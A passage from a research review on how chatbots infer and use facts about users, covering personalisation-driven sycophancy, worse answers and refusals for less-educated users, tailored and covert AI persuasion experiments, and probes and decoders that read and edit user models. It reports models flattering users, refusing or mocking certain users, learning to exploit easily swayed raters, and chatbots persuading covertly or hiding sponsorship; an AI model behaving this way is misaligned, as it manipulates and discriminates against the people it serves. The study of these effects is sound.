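For the three models that changed, the full chat history had a much smaller effect (between 2 and 12 points) than the profile. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may have mattered more than the facts in it. Another possibility is that a summary makes a single complaint about a flatmate look like a lasting grievance. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) also found that models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models that read the earlier chats, and traced much of the increase to the step that extracts memories.

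Agreeing with someone isn't always a fault, because the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or doubt. They wrote 3,298 messages to suit invented users and sent them to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile:

| Added before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
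|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +7.0 points |
| The user's own profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 points |
| A long personal conversation, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
| A long technical conversation, no profile | −1.5 points |

Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the models must have been reacting to the match between the profile and the message. With the right profile, all 14 models became more agreeable, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). The average increase is far below Jain and colleagues' largest figures, partly because the tests differ and partly because Bhattacharjee and colleagues included newer models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used synthetic users, and Jain and colleagues had a small sample, so neither study shows how often this happens in everyday use.

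Memory can mislead a model about facts as well as about the user's conduct. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes models that gave answers that matched a user's earlier statements instead of the truth. Stored information other than opinions can also have this effect. *PersistBench* (2026) includes cases where a model defers to a user because its memory lists the user as an expert.

According to *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), personalisation generally makes models more emotionally supportive, but whether it also makes them less willing to disagree depends on the role the user has given them. Sycophancy also varies by topic. In an Anthropic analysis of real conversations, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but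 in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

### Do some people get worse answers?

A model can also answer less accurately because of what it has been told about the user. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed short biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all did worse on the misconception questions when the biography described someone with little education or limited English. GPT-4's drop on the science questions was not statistically significant.

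Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the user's biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Some refusals mocked the user's English, and in others Claude said the question lay outside the experience of someone from a small village. It answered the same questions correctly for other users. A language model wrote most of the biographies, and they were mostly caricatures. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the effect. All three models tested are also now old.

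Newer studies have found differences in some behaviours but not others. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), GPT-4 and a Llama model never refused harmless requests for advice, whatever the user's age, sex or nationality, but their tone varied. GPT-4, for example, was warmest towards older men born in the United States. The facts people receive can also vary. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) asked Qwen-3-Max whether the border between the United States and Mexico was secure. Users whose answers began with enforcement were 39 years old on average, and those whose answers began with geography were 21.

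The effect of a user's identity can even reverse depending on how the model learns about it. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two open models prompts on sensitive subjects such as race and religion. When users stated that they were Black, the models refused more often. When the request was in African American English instead, refusals almost disappeared, but the replies were more negative, especially about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías suspect that safety training makes models react to explicit words for identity but overlook the same information in a dialect. They wrote the dialect themselves, in one sentence of instructions, so real speakers might get different results.

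### Three causes of unequal treatment

Suppose a chatbot gives a man who left school at 14 a short answer about his heart medicine and leaves out an important risk. Its designers may have told it to keep answers simple for people like him, and it simplified too much. It may have picked up the assumption from its training text that people with little schooling can't follow medical details. Or it may have been trained on ratings from similar users, who gave a thumbs-up to answers that didn't worry them. These causes need different remedies, even though they produce the same reply.

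*Intended personalisation* is the easiest to check, because someone chose it. The company can remove the instruction or the profile and see whether the answer mentions the risk again. It can also ask the man whether he prefers the simple version. He may well say yes, as long as it still mentions the risk.

*Stereotypes learned from data* can persist without anyone's approval. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the text and ratings that developers collect over-represent native English speakers from rich Western countries, so models serve other people less well. This is partly because the models were trained on less of those people's writing. If a difference exists before a company trains on user feedback, that is evidence that the earlier data caused it.

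If a model's behaviour comes from *reward for exploiting a weakness*, the gap between how it treats users with and without that weakness should widen as it trains on approval. The favourite-colour experiment is the clearest example. There is no stereotype that people who like red are easy to manipulate, so the model could only have learned that from the ratings.

These causes can occur together in practice. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that models may have absorbed prejudice from text, and that raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked three collections of human ratings and found only a weak preference for the more agreeable reply, often in cases where agreeing was right. But in one collection, raters clearly favoured replies that endorsed users' mistaken moral claims. Training on ratings that are sound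 on average can therefore still make a model indulge people in the conversations where they most need correcting.

Deleting education, age and ethnicity from the man's profile might reduce the effect of stereotypes. It would do much less to prevent exploitation if training rewards the model for exploiting him, because the model can learn to use anything else that predicts his approval.

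## Whether knowing the person makes persuasion more effective

The chatbots that learned to single out gameable users did so with simulated people. Experiments with real people more often measure whether a chatbot can change opinions or purchases, and several have found large effects. Those effects don't by themselves show that knowing the audience makes a chatbot more persuasive, because a chatbot that gave everyone the same good argument could produce them too.

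A made-up experiment shows how to tell the difference. Researchers randomly divide people into four groups, and everyone talks to the same chatbot:

| What the chatbot does | Support for a new tram line afterwards |
|---|---|
| Talks about gardening | 50% |
| Argues for the tram line, with no information about the person | 60% |
| Argues for it, with the person's true age, job and politics | 63% |
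| Argues for it, with the same traits guessed from the person's old messages | 61% |

The chatbot's general persuasiveness accounts for 10 points. True facts about the person add 3 points and guessed facts add 1, so wrong guesses reduce the gain from tailoring by 2. If a study included only the gardening group and the group with true facts, researchers would find an effect of 13 points but couldn't determine how much of it came from tailoring.

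Even a chatbot that starts with no information about a person learns something about them as they talk. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of persuasive dialogues, includes a case where someone objects that protests block traffic and bother their friends. The model infers that this person cares about practical consequences, so it stops arguing from abstract principles and explains what protests achieve. The person reconsiders, though they might also have done so if the model had kept arguing from principles. An experiment that varies only what the chatbot knows beforehand doesn't measure the effect of what it learns during the conversation.

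### Debates and political opinions

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short debates with either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received sociodemographic data about the participant and others didn't. The best-known result is that GPT-4 with this data was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time when the two weren't equally persuasive. That figure combines the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a person with the effect of giving it the data.

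Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal data isolates the data's effect. The data raised the odds of higher agreement after the debate by an estimated 48.7%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.9% to +127.6%. On the scale of the headline figure, tailored GPT-4 would beat untailored GPT-4 about 60% of the time, with a plausible range of 49% to 69%. The researchers originally reported the difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). After finding a calculation error, they changed this to P = 0.07 in an *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026).

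Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) got a more precise answer from a much larger set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 people in the UK discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and tried three ways of tailoring the model's replies to the person. The simplest put the person's initial opinion, and their written reasons for it, into the model's prompt. The other two also used nine demographic and political facts about the person, one to train the model and the other to choose the most promising of several replies.

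On average, tailoring moved people an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no tailoring method added more than 1 point. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. The persuasive effects of two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.50 points apart.

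These experiments also give a rough idea of how much more persuasive a model could become by learning about someone during a conversation. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points. But a conversation also lets a model present more evidence and answer objections, so learning about the person may account for little of the difference.

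The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Salvi and colleagues' interval is wide enough to include a very small benefit from tailoring, or none. The true effects might still differ, for two reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations lasted nine minutes on average, long enough for an untailored model to learn a good deal about the person, and a model with plenty of evidence to offer may need tailoring less. Neither study tested these explanations.

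Another possibility is that the models received the wrong kind of facts about people. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites an argument by Teeny and Matz that tailoring to people's demographics shouldn't help unless people consider those demographics important, and that tailoring to personality or moral values should work better. This can't fully explain the small gains in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, though, because one of their methods used people's own reasons for their opinions.

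In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found no evidence that tailored messages were much more persuasive than a single generic one. The best estimate is therefore that tailoring makes political messages slightly more persuasive.

### How persuasive chatbots are in 2026

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence to say whether models or people are more persuasive overall, and called for systematic tests of personalisation. Newer experiments have answered which is more persuasive in text conversations, at least with strangers, but have shown less about whether personalisation helps.

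*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six recent models with several kinds of human persuader over 18,978 conversations. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate test, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by about 21p, compared with about 7p for a conversation with a canvasser.

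This study doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring messages to the person, because the researchers never varied what the AI knew about them. Its results suggest that the AI's advantage came mostly from how much it wrote. The models averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or open questions were also no more persuasive than those who relied on facts, so attention to the individual gave them no obvious advantage.

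Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

A chatbot also needs an opportunity to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people an assistant for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some of the assistants began covertly arguing against their user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others in the study kept an ordinary assistant, and some of these people had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

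Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by an estimated 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although a more sensitive index of three questions showed a small effect. During those eight weeks, the assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. When it did raise the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

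The timing also differed, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey.

Velez and colleagues' experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring either, because no group received the same arguments from a chatbot that knew less about them. Participants in any group who already used another AI system could bring a summary of their preferences from it. The persuasive chatbots used one fact about each person, their earlier opinion, but only to decide which side to argue.

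### Choosing stocks and giving money

Tailoring had a much larger effect in an experiment on investment advice. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The stocks were about equally good, and the AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it framed its arguments around their demographic details and values. The recommendation, the evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

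With this tailoring, 59.2% of people reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it. The tailoring also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). Matching the AI's style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

People can reasonably change their minds after hearing how a choice relates to their own lives. An investor who needs the money soon, for example, has good reason to avoid a volatile stock. But the AI's recommendation didn't depend on the participant's circumstances. If the researchers had assigned a different ranking, the AI would have used the same circumstances to argue for it. Participants noticed that the AI had more influence on them, but they didn't rate it as more trustworthy or its advice as more correct. A company that looked only at satisfaction ratings would have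 missed the effect.

Tailoring may have worked better here than in politics because hardly anyone has a settled opinion about three unnamed companies. The sample was also small, so the true effect could be much smaller than the estimate.

Tailoring a message to wrong facts about the reader can make it less persuasive than a generic message. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared generic donation appeals with appeals tailored to the reader and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person. Correctly tailored appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies, while wrongly tailored appeals did worse than generic ones in both.

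Tailoring a message to a guessed trait can make it less persuasive if the guess is wrong. If a wrong guess reduces persuasion twice as much as a correct guess increases it, tailoring helps on average only when the system is right more than two thirds of the time. Models are often less accurate than that for traits such as age. Experiments that give the system true facts about a person may therefore overstate how persuasive it would be using its own inferences.

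### The Reddit experiment

One experiment used inferred traits to try to persuade people who hadn't volunteered for a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The researchers didn't ask users or moderators for consent. Some of the accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish their results.

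Some of the AI comments responded only to the post. Others were also tailored to the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had inferred from the poster's history. According to a draft summary by the researchers, the tailored comments earned deltas about 18% of the time and the generic ones about 17%, compared with about 3% for human comments.

Comparing AI comments that used inferred traits with generic ones is the right way to isolate the traits' effect, but the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also didn't know the posters' true traits, so they couldn't tell whether knowing the traits didn't help or the guesses were wrong. Even the generic comments could draw on plenty of information about the posters' reasoning, because people on this forum explain why they hold their opinions.

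The gap between the AI and human comments is harder to interpret. Human commenters chose which posts to answer, so they may have answered different posts than the AI did, and some users may have awarded deltas because of experiences that the AI had invented. A delta is also given publicly by someone who came to the forum to hear opposing views, and it doesn't measure how far that person's opinion moved or whether the change lasted.

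### What an average can hide

An average gain of 0.43 points could mean that tailoring moves everyone slightly, or that it moves 2% of people by an extra 21.5 points and has no effect on anyone else. The second case would be far more worrying, but the average would be the same in both. In a study the size of Rahman and colleagues', 2% would be about five people. Their exploratory analysis suggests that people with less investment expertise may be easier to sway, but a larger study would have to confirm this.

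A system can also use what it knows to choose whom to persuade, which none of these comparisons measures. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the open conversation moved initial supporters of basic income 0.42 standard deviations against it, but moved initial opponents only 0.22 in favour. A campaign against basic income that could hold only a limited number of conversations would therefore gain a lot by finding the policy's supporters, even if it told them all the same thing.

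Effects might also grow as people come to know and trust an assistant. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version remembered the earlier conversations, another had a profile from a questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot grew equally with all three versions. In a test of over-reliance, tailoring also didn't make people more likely to accept impossible suggestions.

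The chatbot's memory may have affected how much people revealed. The number of personal disclosures per conversation rose by about 0.16 a day with the untailored chatbot and 0.25 a day with the one that had a memory. However, people didn't report disclosing more, and the researchers didn't correct the result for the many outcomes they examined. If the result holds up, a chatbot with a memory could gradually collect more information for tailoring its responses, even if it never changed anyone's opinion.

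On the first day, people were less inclined to follow advice from either personalised chatbot. The one with a memory had nothing stored yet, so the likely cause is its instruction to personalise. Comparisons of tailored and untailored systems should therefore give both the same instructions where possible, or they may measure the effect of the instructions instead of the effect of having facts about the user.

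Velez and colleagues' twelve-week study is closer to ordinary use than a five-day one. Covert persuasion in their study had a somewhat larger effect on people who had trusted the assistant beforehand (0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Changes in opinion are also a poor guide to changes in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. It found no evidence across its experiments that the conversations with the largest effects on attitudes also had the largest effects on behaviour. Small gains from tailoring political arguments therefore don't rule out a larger effect of tailoring on what people buy.

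### Advertising in assistants

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. These are the shares of people who chose a sponsored book:

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
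| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, so most of the effect came from the instruction to persuade. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels wasn't statistically significant. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less effective but harder to detect. People in that group scored under 10% on a measure of how accurately they identified the promoted books.

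The experiment didn't vary what the chatbot knew about the shopper, so it again measures general persuasiveness. A chatbot that has just asked what someone likes to read can tailor its sales pitch to the answer, but it might sell as many sponsored books by giving everyone the same pitch.

Advertising in real assistants has so far used personal information mainly to choose which ad to show. When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, it said it would match them to the topic of the conversation and could also use past chats and the user's responses to earlier ads. It said the ads would appear separately from ChatGPT's answers and wouldn't influence them. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to select ads and other content on its platforms.

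Choosing an ad this way is closer to ordinary targeted advertising than to the persuasive chatbot in the book experiment. *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025) reviewed 53 experiments and found that personalised ads were generally more effective than generic ones. An assistant could increase this effect by working the promotion into its own advice, as the book-selling chatbot did. To measure how much the assistant's user model contributed, researchers would need to have it promote the same products with and without access to what it had stored about each person.

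## Reading and editing the user model inside a network

When a chatbot's model forms a guess about a user while reading the conversation, that guess exists only in the model's activations. To learn whether the model takes someone for a teenager, researchers have to find the guess among thousands of numbers. They then have to change it to see whether it affects what the model writes. Notes that the chatbot has stored about a user are easier to test, because the company can delete them and see whether the replies change.

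### TalkTuner, a dashboard for users

TalkTuner was an early prototype that let ordinary users see and edit a chatbot's internal model of them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which was built around the open model LLaMa2Chat-13B. While someone chats, a panel beside the conversation shows the model's current guesses about their age, gender, education and economic status. The user can also change a guess and see how the replies change.

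To train probes for these attributes, the team needed conversations labelled with them. Real ones are scarce, so the team used 13,900 synthetic conversations in which a language model played users of different ages, incomes and so on. It then trained a linear probe to predict each attribute and took a steering direction from the probe's weights. When a user changes their age on the dashboard, the system steers the activations towards the new age while the model writes its reply.

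Relying on synthetic conversations is risky because a language model playing a teenager writes what it has learned to associate with teenagers, so a probe could do well by detecting stereotypes. A study with 19 real users was a more useful test. After six turns, the system's guesses were right 78% of the time. They were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Both figures are below 78%, evidently because they include earlier turns, when the model had less information. With so few participants, one or two unusual people could account for much of the gap between men and women, but Llama also identified men more often than women in the donated ChatGPT histories.

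Participants liked seeing the guesses, and the dashboard increased their sense of control and helped them notice biased behaviour. But a user who changes "low income" to "high income" can see only that the replies are different. The dashboard covers four attributes, so the user can't tell whether the edit also changed the model's guesses about anything else.

### From a cue to a reply

A working dashboard doesn't prove that the model uses the information on display. *What Kind of User Are You* (2025), by the TalkTuner team, examined this with causal mediation analysis. The team first measured how changing a user's attributes in the text affected the probe's reading of the activations. They then changed the activations directly and measured the effect on the model's reply.

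Suppose a user asks for a gift idea and mentions either grandchildren or classmates. If this changes the age the probe predicts, the cue has reached the activations. If editing the age in the activations then changes the suggested gift, the activations can affect the reply. The second result alone would show that researchers can change the reply by editing the activations, but it would not be evidence that users' own words ever change the activations in the same way.

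Ordinary words can change the age a model infers for a user. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes age probes for Llama-3.2 3B, a small open model, with four categories from child to older adult. The message "I like dinosaurs and eating candy" consistently activated the direction for a child, and a question about fun things to do in retirement activated the one for an older adult. Ablation experiments, which remove parts of the input or the computation to see what affects the result, showed that the nouns most typical of an age group were responsible for these activations.

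When a person of a different age took over the conversation, the model also revised its guess, typically after about one turn, or immediately if the text announced the new user. But stating an identity doesn't always correct a wrong guess. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández gave models conversations with stereotyped cues, and for a number of demographic groups the stereotyped inference persisted even after the user claimed a different identity. Steering the activations towards the stated identity reduced the problem.

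These results are compatible because when a new person takes over, the cues in their messages all point to the new age. If one person corrects a stereotype instead, the cues that produced it are still in the conversation, and the model has to weigh them against a single statement. A correction box that only adds a sentence to the conversation may therefore be less effective than editing the activations.

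### What the model believes may not be true

Researchers who study user models usually want to know what the network believes about a user. "Belief" here means information that leads the network to respond as if something were true. It may differ from the truth and from what a probe can decode.

Suppose a nurse asks for a child's dose of painkiller and gets a reply written for a worried parent. The nurse may have given the child's weight in kilograms and used the drug's generic name, and the activations may contain traces of both. A probe trained on people's real jobs could learn to detect such traces and correctly classify the user as a nurse, even though the model is treating the user as a parent. An auditor who relied on this probe would wrongly conclude that the model had identified the user as a nurse.

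Asking a model what it has inferred about a user doesn't always reveal the inference. A model may have learned not to state guesses about a user's gender but still suggest a dress when the user asks what to wear to a wedding.

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such suggestions as the standard. The researchers work at Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for examining AI systems. They use the term *revealed belief* for a user attribute that the model's replies imply. For example, if a model answers a question about renewing a driving licence by naming an office in Tokyo, it is behaving as if the user lives in Japan. The researchers ask the model several such questions, have another model judge what each reply assumes about the user, and average the results.

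A probe or other decoder should then pass two tests. Its readings should agree with the revealed belief, and editing the activations to change the reading should change the revealed belief too. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that passing both doesn't prove that they have found the model's "true" representation of the user, which may not be well defined. They argue that for most purposes it is enough to predict how the model will behave, including after an edit.

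A model's choices might also be too inconsistent for any single belief to explain. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a test for this that applies to beliefs in general. The researchers give a model the same information with different instructions, each of which sets a different decision problem, and check whether one hidden number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, can predict all its responses. They restrict how this number may translate into choices, because a flexible enough formula could explain almost any behaviour.

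An auditor could apply the test to a user's age. If a chatbot assigns a 70% probability to the user being a child, it should take every precaution that is worth taking at 70%. These might include using simpler words, leaving the wine out of a recipe, and suggesting that the user ask an adult before using the oven. If its vocabulary makes sense only at a probability of 10% and its recipe only at 90%, the auditor shouldn't report a single probability as the chatbot's belief.

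### Asking a decoder in plain language

A probe detects only the attribute it was trained on, so an auditor needs a new one for every attribute. Choi and colleagues instead used LatentQA to train decoders that accept any question about the user. In LatentQA, a language model takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language.

The researchers began with 80 attributes, such as gender, religion and how often someone exercises. For each one, language models wrote system prompts (background instructions that the user doesn't see) that revealed the attribute, and user messages whose best answer depended on it. In one example, the system prompt says that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. The researchers kept an example only if the model's replies revealed the intended attribute more strongly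 than they did without the system prompt. They needed this comparison because models have default assumptions, such as that a user lives in the United States.

Only 78,964 of 399,232 examples passed this filter for Llama-3.1 8B, and 109,514 of 421,632 for the 70B version. In the other examples, roughly three quarters or more of the total, the system prompt hinted at something about the user that the replies didn't clearly reflect, though some of those examples were of poor quality.

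Each decoder started as a copy of the model it was going to read. During training, it received only the activations from the user's message, not the system prompt that contained the answer, so it had to rely on whatever the model had carried over into its processing of the message. The researchers left six attributes out of the training data to test whether the decoder could still answer questions about them.

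The decoder often worked on these new attributes and on conversations in unfamiliar formats, usually doing about as well as asking the model directly, or better. Direct questions also worked well in many of the tests with the smaller Llama, particularly in multiple-choice form. They worked less well for gender, which models may be more reluctant to discuss.

The hardest test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations with people who had described themselves in a survey. For the 8B model, the decoder identified users' gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for direct questions. For the 70B model, the decoder was right 47% of the time, compared with 26% for free-form direct questions and 6% for multiple-choice ones. These results are poor evidence of users' gender, because always guessing the more common gender would be right about half the time. They suggest that direct questions may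 become less useful as models get larger, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

The decoder predicted the 8B model's revealed belief about a user's gender better than it predicted the user's actual gender. It matched that belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' true gender. This supports the distinction between the nurse and the parent, but only for one attribute in one small model. The researchers couldn't find suitable questions for the other attributes or for the 70B model. For instance, when they asked the Llama models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman, whoever the user was.

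### Reading well and editing badly

Choi and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information the decoders detect. They adjusted the model's activations until the decoder's output changed, for example from Switzerland to Lebanon, then put the edited activations back into the model and examined the text it produced.

They compared a decoder that read all of the model's layers with one that read only a middle layer. Both identified users' attributes about equally well. But edits made with the all-layer decoder usually changed the model's behaviour, while edits made with the middle-layer decoder changed that decoder's own answer and had much less effect on the model. An auditor who checked only the decoders' accuracy would have rated them the same.

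Training data had a similar effect. A decoder trained on an older, more general dataset identified attributes almost perfectly in one collection of synthetic descriptions, but it did significantly worse than decoders trained on the new data when the researchers used it to edit activations from the same collection.

They also tested the decoders on edits made with an independent method. By tracing the computation behind the model's answers, they found small sets of neurons that influenced which country it assigned to the user: 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. In one test, the user talks about starting each day with a Korean stew and pickled vegetables, and the model fills in the "country" line of an imaginary encyclopedia entry about the user. Amplifying the France neurons made the model more likely to answer "France". The decoder's reading shifted with the model's answer,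 although the decoder had not been trained on edits of this kind.

This is stronger evidence than agreement on unedited conversations. A decoder could learn that Korean food usually means a Korean user, without using the model's inference about the user. But when the researchers amplify the French neurons, the text still mentions only Korean food, so the decoder must be responding to the change inside the model. The evidence covers only a few countries, and the descriptions were deliberately stereotypical.

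*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) makes the decoder easier to check. An encoder first reduces the activations to a small number of active concepts, and the decoder has to answer from those. The paper reports that the system accurately identifies user attributes, and a person can see which concepts were active when it did.

### Belief Self-Distillation, step by step

Choi and colleagues trained their decoders on synthetic prompts. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses existing chat data, with the model's own answers as labels. Its method, Belief Self-Distillation (BSD), compresses the model's beliefs about a user into 128 numbers that researchers can read and edit.

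The researchers first elicit the model's beliefs by asking it multiple-choice questions after each conversation $c$. The questions cover 13 attributes of the user, including gender, education, income and emotional state. They ask each question in at least four versions and rotate the options, because models can favour a particular letter. The averaged probabilities for attribute $a$ form the belief $b_a(c)$, which for education might be 80% university and 20% school.

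The next step uses two frozen copies of the model, whose weights never change. The "teacher" reads the conversation, and the researchers take its activations $h_T$ at the last position in one chosen layer. A matrix $A$ compresses these roughly 4,000 numbers into a vector of 128:

$$v = A\,h_T$$

The "student" never sees the conversation. It receives only a question, such as which level of education the user has. A second matrix, $B$, turns the 128 numbers back into a full-length vector, which the researchers add to the student's own activations $h_S$:

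$$h_S' = h_S + B\,v$$

The student then answers the question, and its probabilities are $\hat b_a(c)$. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$ to bring the student's answers as close as possible to the beliefs from the first step:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{c,a}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(b_a(c)\,\|\,\hat b_a(c)\big)\Big]$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, over all conversations and attributes. If the original belief is 80% university and the student answers 50%, the loss is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.5)+0.2\ln(0.2/0.5)\approx 0.19$. If the student answers 75%, the loss falls to about 0.007.

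The student's only information about this user is the 128 numbers. The teacher's activations also come from the conversation alone, before any question, so the same vector has to contain the answers for all 13 attributes. These constraints push $A$ to keep whatever supports the model's answers about the user and to drop the rest.

The compression lost little. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes on the 128 numbers predicted the model's preferred answer 77% of the time, compared with 80% for probes on the full activations. These figures measure agreement with the model's answers, not whether those answers were true.

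### How well the edits work

To change a belief, Holmov and colleagues average the 128 numbers over conversations where the model believed one thing, such as that the user was a man. They do the same for conversations where it believed the user was a woman, and use the difference between the two averages as the edit. Ordinary steering does the same with the full activations. The researchers tested 86 such changes on 50 conversations each and counted how often the model's answer flipped:

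| Model | BSD edit | Ordinary steering | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The learned matrix $B$ accounts for part of the advantage. Replacing $B$ with a random matrix of the same kind, while keeping the same 128 numbers, weakened the edits for 85 of the 86 changes in Llama, 62 in Qwen and 71 in OLMo.

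The comparison still favours BSD somewhat, because the score counts changes in multiple-choice answers. BSD trained $B$ to control those answers, while ordinary steering had no such training. Success in this test doesn't guarantee an equal effect on open-ended writing, such as a letter of advice or a travel plan. Holmov and colleagues give examples of edits that changed open-ended writing, such as the gender of a story's main character, but they don't report how often this happened.

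The edits also changed attributes they weren't meant to change. In Llama, an edit that flipped its target 78% of the time flipped the other 12 attributes an average of 37% of the time, so changing one attribute also changed four or five others. Some of this may come from associations in the model rather than from imprecise editing. If an edit makes the model represent a user as poor, its estimate of their education may also fall, because poverty and less schooling often appear together in its training text. Either way, a user who corrects the system by saying they have little money might find that it now explains things as if they had left school early.

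Reliability varied by attribute as well. Edits to the user's continent worked 75% of the time in Llama but only 18% in Qwen. The paper also finds that whether a model refuses a request depends partly on the intent it infers.

### Why explicit cues are a poor guide

Holmov and colleagues also used the method to check a common shortcut. Many studies create a user by adding a statement to the prompt, such as "I don't have much money", and then train probes to detect the attribute. In Llama, these probes averaged an F1 score of 0.99 on new prompts with similar statements, but only 0.43 on conversations without planted statements, where chance was 0.34. The other two models showed the same drop. Probes trained on beliefs from the unedited conversations scored 0.70 on such conversations and 0.72 on the explicit statements.

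A probe can therefore be almost perfect in a laboratory test and nearly useless in an ordinary chat, perhaps because it has learned to recognise what the user states instead of what the model believes. But some of the drop could come from scoring, because the two tests differed in their correct answers as well as their cues. The correct answer was what the user had stated in the explicit test, and what the model believed in the natural one.

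Only about 27,000 of the items in the "natural" collection are real conversations. The other 31,000 or so are adversarial prompts from a safety dataset, which the researchers included to cover attitudes that are rare in everyday chats. The result doesn't mean that TalkTuner's probes would fall to 0.43, because they were trained on whole conversations and did reasonably well with real people.

BSD can find only the beliefs that researchers ask about. If a model treats users differently because it thinks they are lonely, but no question mentions loneliness, the 128 numbers may not reflect that belief.

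A readout also needs a baseline. When Holmov and colleagues decoded the average of all users, each of the three models described a middle-income European man with no interest in politics and no strong emotions. Confidence was low for most parts of this description. A dashboard that showed only the most likely answer for each attribute would present this default as a finding about each new user.

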